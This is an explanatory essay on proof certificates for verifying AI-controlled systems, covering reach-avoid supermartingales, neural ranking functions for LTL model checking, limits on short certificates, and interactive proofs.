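These results apply to monitors, which can store recorded runs as a tree, where runs share beginnings, or as a graph, where they can also share endings. A graph with thirty forks in a row, whose branches rejoin after each fork, represents 2³⁰ runs with only about 90 nodes. A tree needs a separate leaf for each run, so it is larger, and checking it takes less computation relative to its size.

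### A supermartingale for a cooling system

Ammann proposes that AI systems search for certificates and that a small, trusted program check them, so Safeguarded AI does not depend on an algorithm that can decide every case. A typical claim in Dalrymple's version is that if condition A holds now, the probability of B at some later time lies within a given range. Both versions mention reach-avoid supermartingales as one kind of certificate for claims about probability.

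Suppose an AI system cools a laboratory. Let x be how many degrees too warm the room is. While x is above 0, it falls by one each minute with probability 3/4 and rises by one with probability 1/4. The room starts at x = 2, the target is 0, and 12 or more is unsafe. The model has infinitely many states because x has no upper limit.

Đorđe Žikelić and co-authors defined reach-avoid supermartingales in 2023. To show that the room reaches the target without first becoming unsafe, with probability at least p, we need a function V that meets these conditions:

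- V is never negative, and it is at most 1 at the start.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- There is an ε > 0 such that, at every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is at most V − ε.

Try V(x) = 2^(x−2), which is 1 at the start. One degree less halves V and one degree more doubles it, so the expected value after one step is

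3/4 × V(x)/2 + 1/4 × 2V(x) = 7/8 × V(x) = V(x) − V(x)/8.

When x is at least 1, V is at least 1/2, so it falls by at least 1/16 on average. This one inequality covers infinitely many states. At x = 12, V is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so p can be 1 − 1/1,024, or about 99.9 per cent.

This works because V starts at 1 and does not rise on average. The room therefore reaches V = 1,024 with probability at most 1/1,024, since a higher probability would push the average above 1. V also cannot keep falling by 1/16 on average forever, because it is never negative, so the room eventually reaches the target or an unsafe state.

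The true probability of reaching 12 degrees first is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so this bound is about 65 times too high. The function 2.9^(x−2) also meets the conditions and gives a bound of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. The linear function V(x) = x/2 is valid too, but it only shows that the probability is at most 1/6. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) shows the same problem with linear functions and uses neural networks to get tighter bounds.

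Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, extended supermartingale certificates to all LTL properties of Markov chains with countably many states. In their example, a casino gives a gambler one dollar and unlimited credit. He wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a coin that is fair while he is solvent and slightly unfair while he is in debt. The casino wants to know whether he eventually stays in debt for ever. He does, with probability 1, because he always falls into debt again and each time has some chance of never getting out.

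The certificates split such a property into claims that the chain reaches certain regions and stays in them. In work supported by ARIA's programme, Abate and Ichtchenko proved that if a property holds with probability 1, a certificate for it exists. For other probabilities, certificates can come as close to the true value as desired. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but does not show how to find it or write it down.

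### Neural ranking functions for LTL

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) uses the term "neural proof" for a proof rule together with a learned function that satisfies it. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, also with support from ARIA's programme, applied this idea to LTL requirements on circuits. Their method starts, like SPIN's, with a Büchi automaton for the negated formula and its product with the model. Instead of searching the product for accepting cycles, they train a neural network to compute a ranking function V that

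- never increases when the product takes a step;
- decreases whenever it leaves an accepting state.

V has only finitely many values, so no run of the model can pass through accepting states infinitely often. The requirement therefore holds on every run.

One of their examples is a buffer that repeatedly fills up to seven packets and empties. It must be full infinitely often. While the automaton waits for a full buffer, V can be one more than the number of steps until the buffer is next full. V is then 8 when the buffer is empty and falls to 1 as it fills.

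The tool trains the network on random runs, rounds its weights and passes the network to an SMT solver. The solver looks for a step, anywhere in the state space, that breaks one of the two conditions. If the solver finds one, the tool adds that step to the training data and tries again. If none exists, the requirement is proved, regardless of how the network was trained.

Giacobbe and colleagues used small networks, with hidden layers of eight and five neurons, on 194 tasks from ten circuit designs. Each tool had five hours per task:

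| Tool | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| neural ranking functions | 180 |
| a leading commercial tool | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |

Within eight minutes per task, the neural tool solved as many tasks as nuXmv did in five hours. But it solved none of the ten tasks for the video controller design, because training got stuck before the network met the conditions even on the sampled runs. The commercial tool solved all ten. The tasks are all based on the same ten designs at different sizes, so the results may not carry over to other circuits.

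The experiment is better evidence that certificates can be learned than that they are easy to check. Training was faster than checking on 97 per cent of tasks, and at least ten times faster on 46 per cent. The checker was also a full SMT solver rather than a small program that someone could verify by hand. An SMT solver can produce a proof of its answer for a simpler program to check, and both versions of the programme include such proofs among their certificates.

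### Where short certificates do not exist

Some correct circuits probably have no short certificate of correctness, so a better search would not find one. A certificate is short here if its length is polynomial in the length of the model and the formula, and the checker is assumed to run in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has such a certificate. LTL model checking on circuits is PSPACE-complete, so if every correct circuit had a short certificate, NP would equal PSPACE, contrary to the standard conjecture.

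For a correct circuit, a table that lists the value of the ranking function V for every state is always a valid certificate. But a circuit with 60 bits of memory has up to 2⁶⁰ states, about 10¹⁸, and the table may have no short description.

For 2EXPTIME-complete problems, such as LTL on MDPs, we can prove without any conjecture that some correct instances have no short certificate. If they all had one, a computer could solve the problem in exponential time by trying every short certificate, which contradicts the hierarchy theorems. However, the hard instances require longer and longer formulas.

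When a safety problem is undecidable, even certificates of unlimited length cannot cover every safe program. If a proof system could prove safety for exactly the counter programs that never reach a bad state, an algorithm could decide whether any counter program is safe. It would run the program while checking all possible proofs one after another, until either the program reached a bad state or a proof turned up. No such algorithm exists, so every sound proof system leaves some safe programs without a proof.

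This does not contradict the theorem of Abate and Ichtchenko. Their certificates are mathematical functions on infinitely many states, and some may have no finite description that a program could check.

### Easier cases, provable designs and interactive proofs

These limits apply to the hardest instances, which engineers may rarely encounter. SLAM almost always reached a definite answer on Windows drivers despite its exponential worst case, and the best tool in the 2025 hardware competition produced certificates for many correct circuits. These results are good evidence that checking is often practical for drivers and circuits, but weaker evidence that it will be for the programme's most ambitious goals, such as models of epidemics or power grids with neural controllers.

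Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to verify. Dalrymple planned to train neural controllers with verification in mind and to give them guarantees over a limited time, which makes several otherwise undecidable problems decidable. Ammann describes a system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. If the monitor switches to the backup in time, a proof about the monitor and the backup can be enough, however complicated the main controller is. Performance drops whenever the monitor steps in unnecessarily. The 2026 version cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, which was to train such controllers, and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. The programme therefore has less money to find out whether provable controllers can compete with ordinary ones.

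A third reply is to accept interactive proofs, in which the checker asks the prover random questions instead of reading a fixed certificate. Suppose a prover claims to know how many assignments satisfy x ∨ y. The checker replaces the formula with the polynomial f(x, y) = x + y − xy, which has the same values as the formula when x and y are 0 or 1.

1. An honest prover claims that the number is 3 and sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = x + 1. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
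2. The checker picks a random number, say 5, and calculates f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 5 + 1 = 6. This equals g(5), so it accepts.
3. A dishonest prover who claims 4 has to send a different polynomial, such as 2x + 1. At 5 this gives 11 instead of 6, so the checker rejects it.

Two different straight lines agree in at most one point, so if the checker calculates modulo a prime near one billion, the lie succeeds with probability of about one in a billion. With n variables, the protocol takes n rounds, although there are 2ⁿ assignments. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that an extension of this method works for every problem in PSPACE.

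The provers in such protocols were long too slow for practical use. In 2023, Eszter Couillard and co-authors built a faster one based on binary decision diagrams. It evaluates quantified Boolean formulas, a standard PSPACE-complete problem, and takes a constant factor longer than solving the problem without a proof. The checker's running time was negligible, and its probability of accepting a wrong answer was at most 10⁻¹⁰.

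Interactive proofs with a single prover cannot verify problems beyond PSPACE, so they do not help with the hardest cases of LTL on MDPs or with undecidable problems. They also reduce only the checker's work, and the prover may still need exponential time. An AI system acting as the prover would have to find structure in the problem to avoid the full computation.
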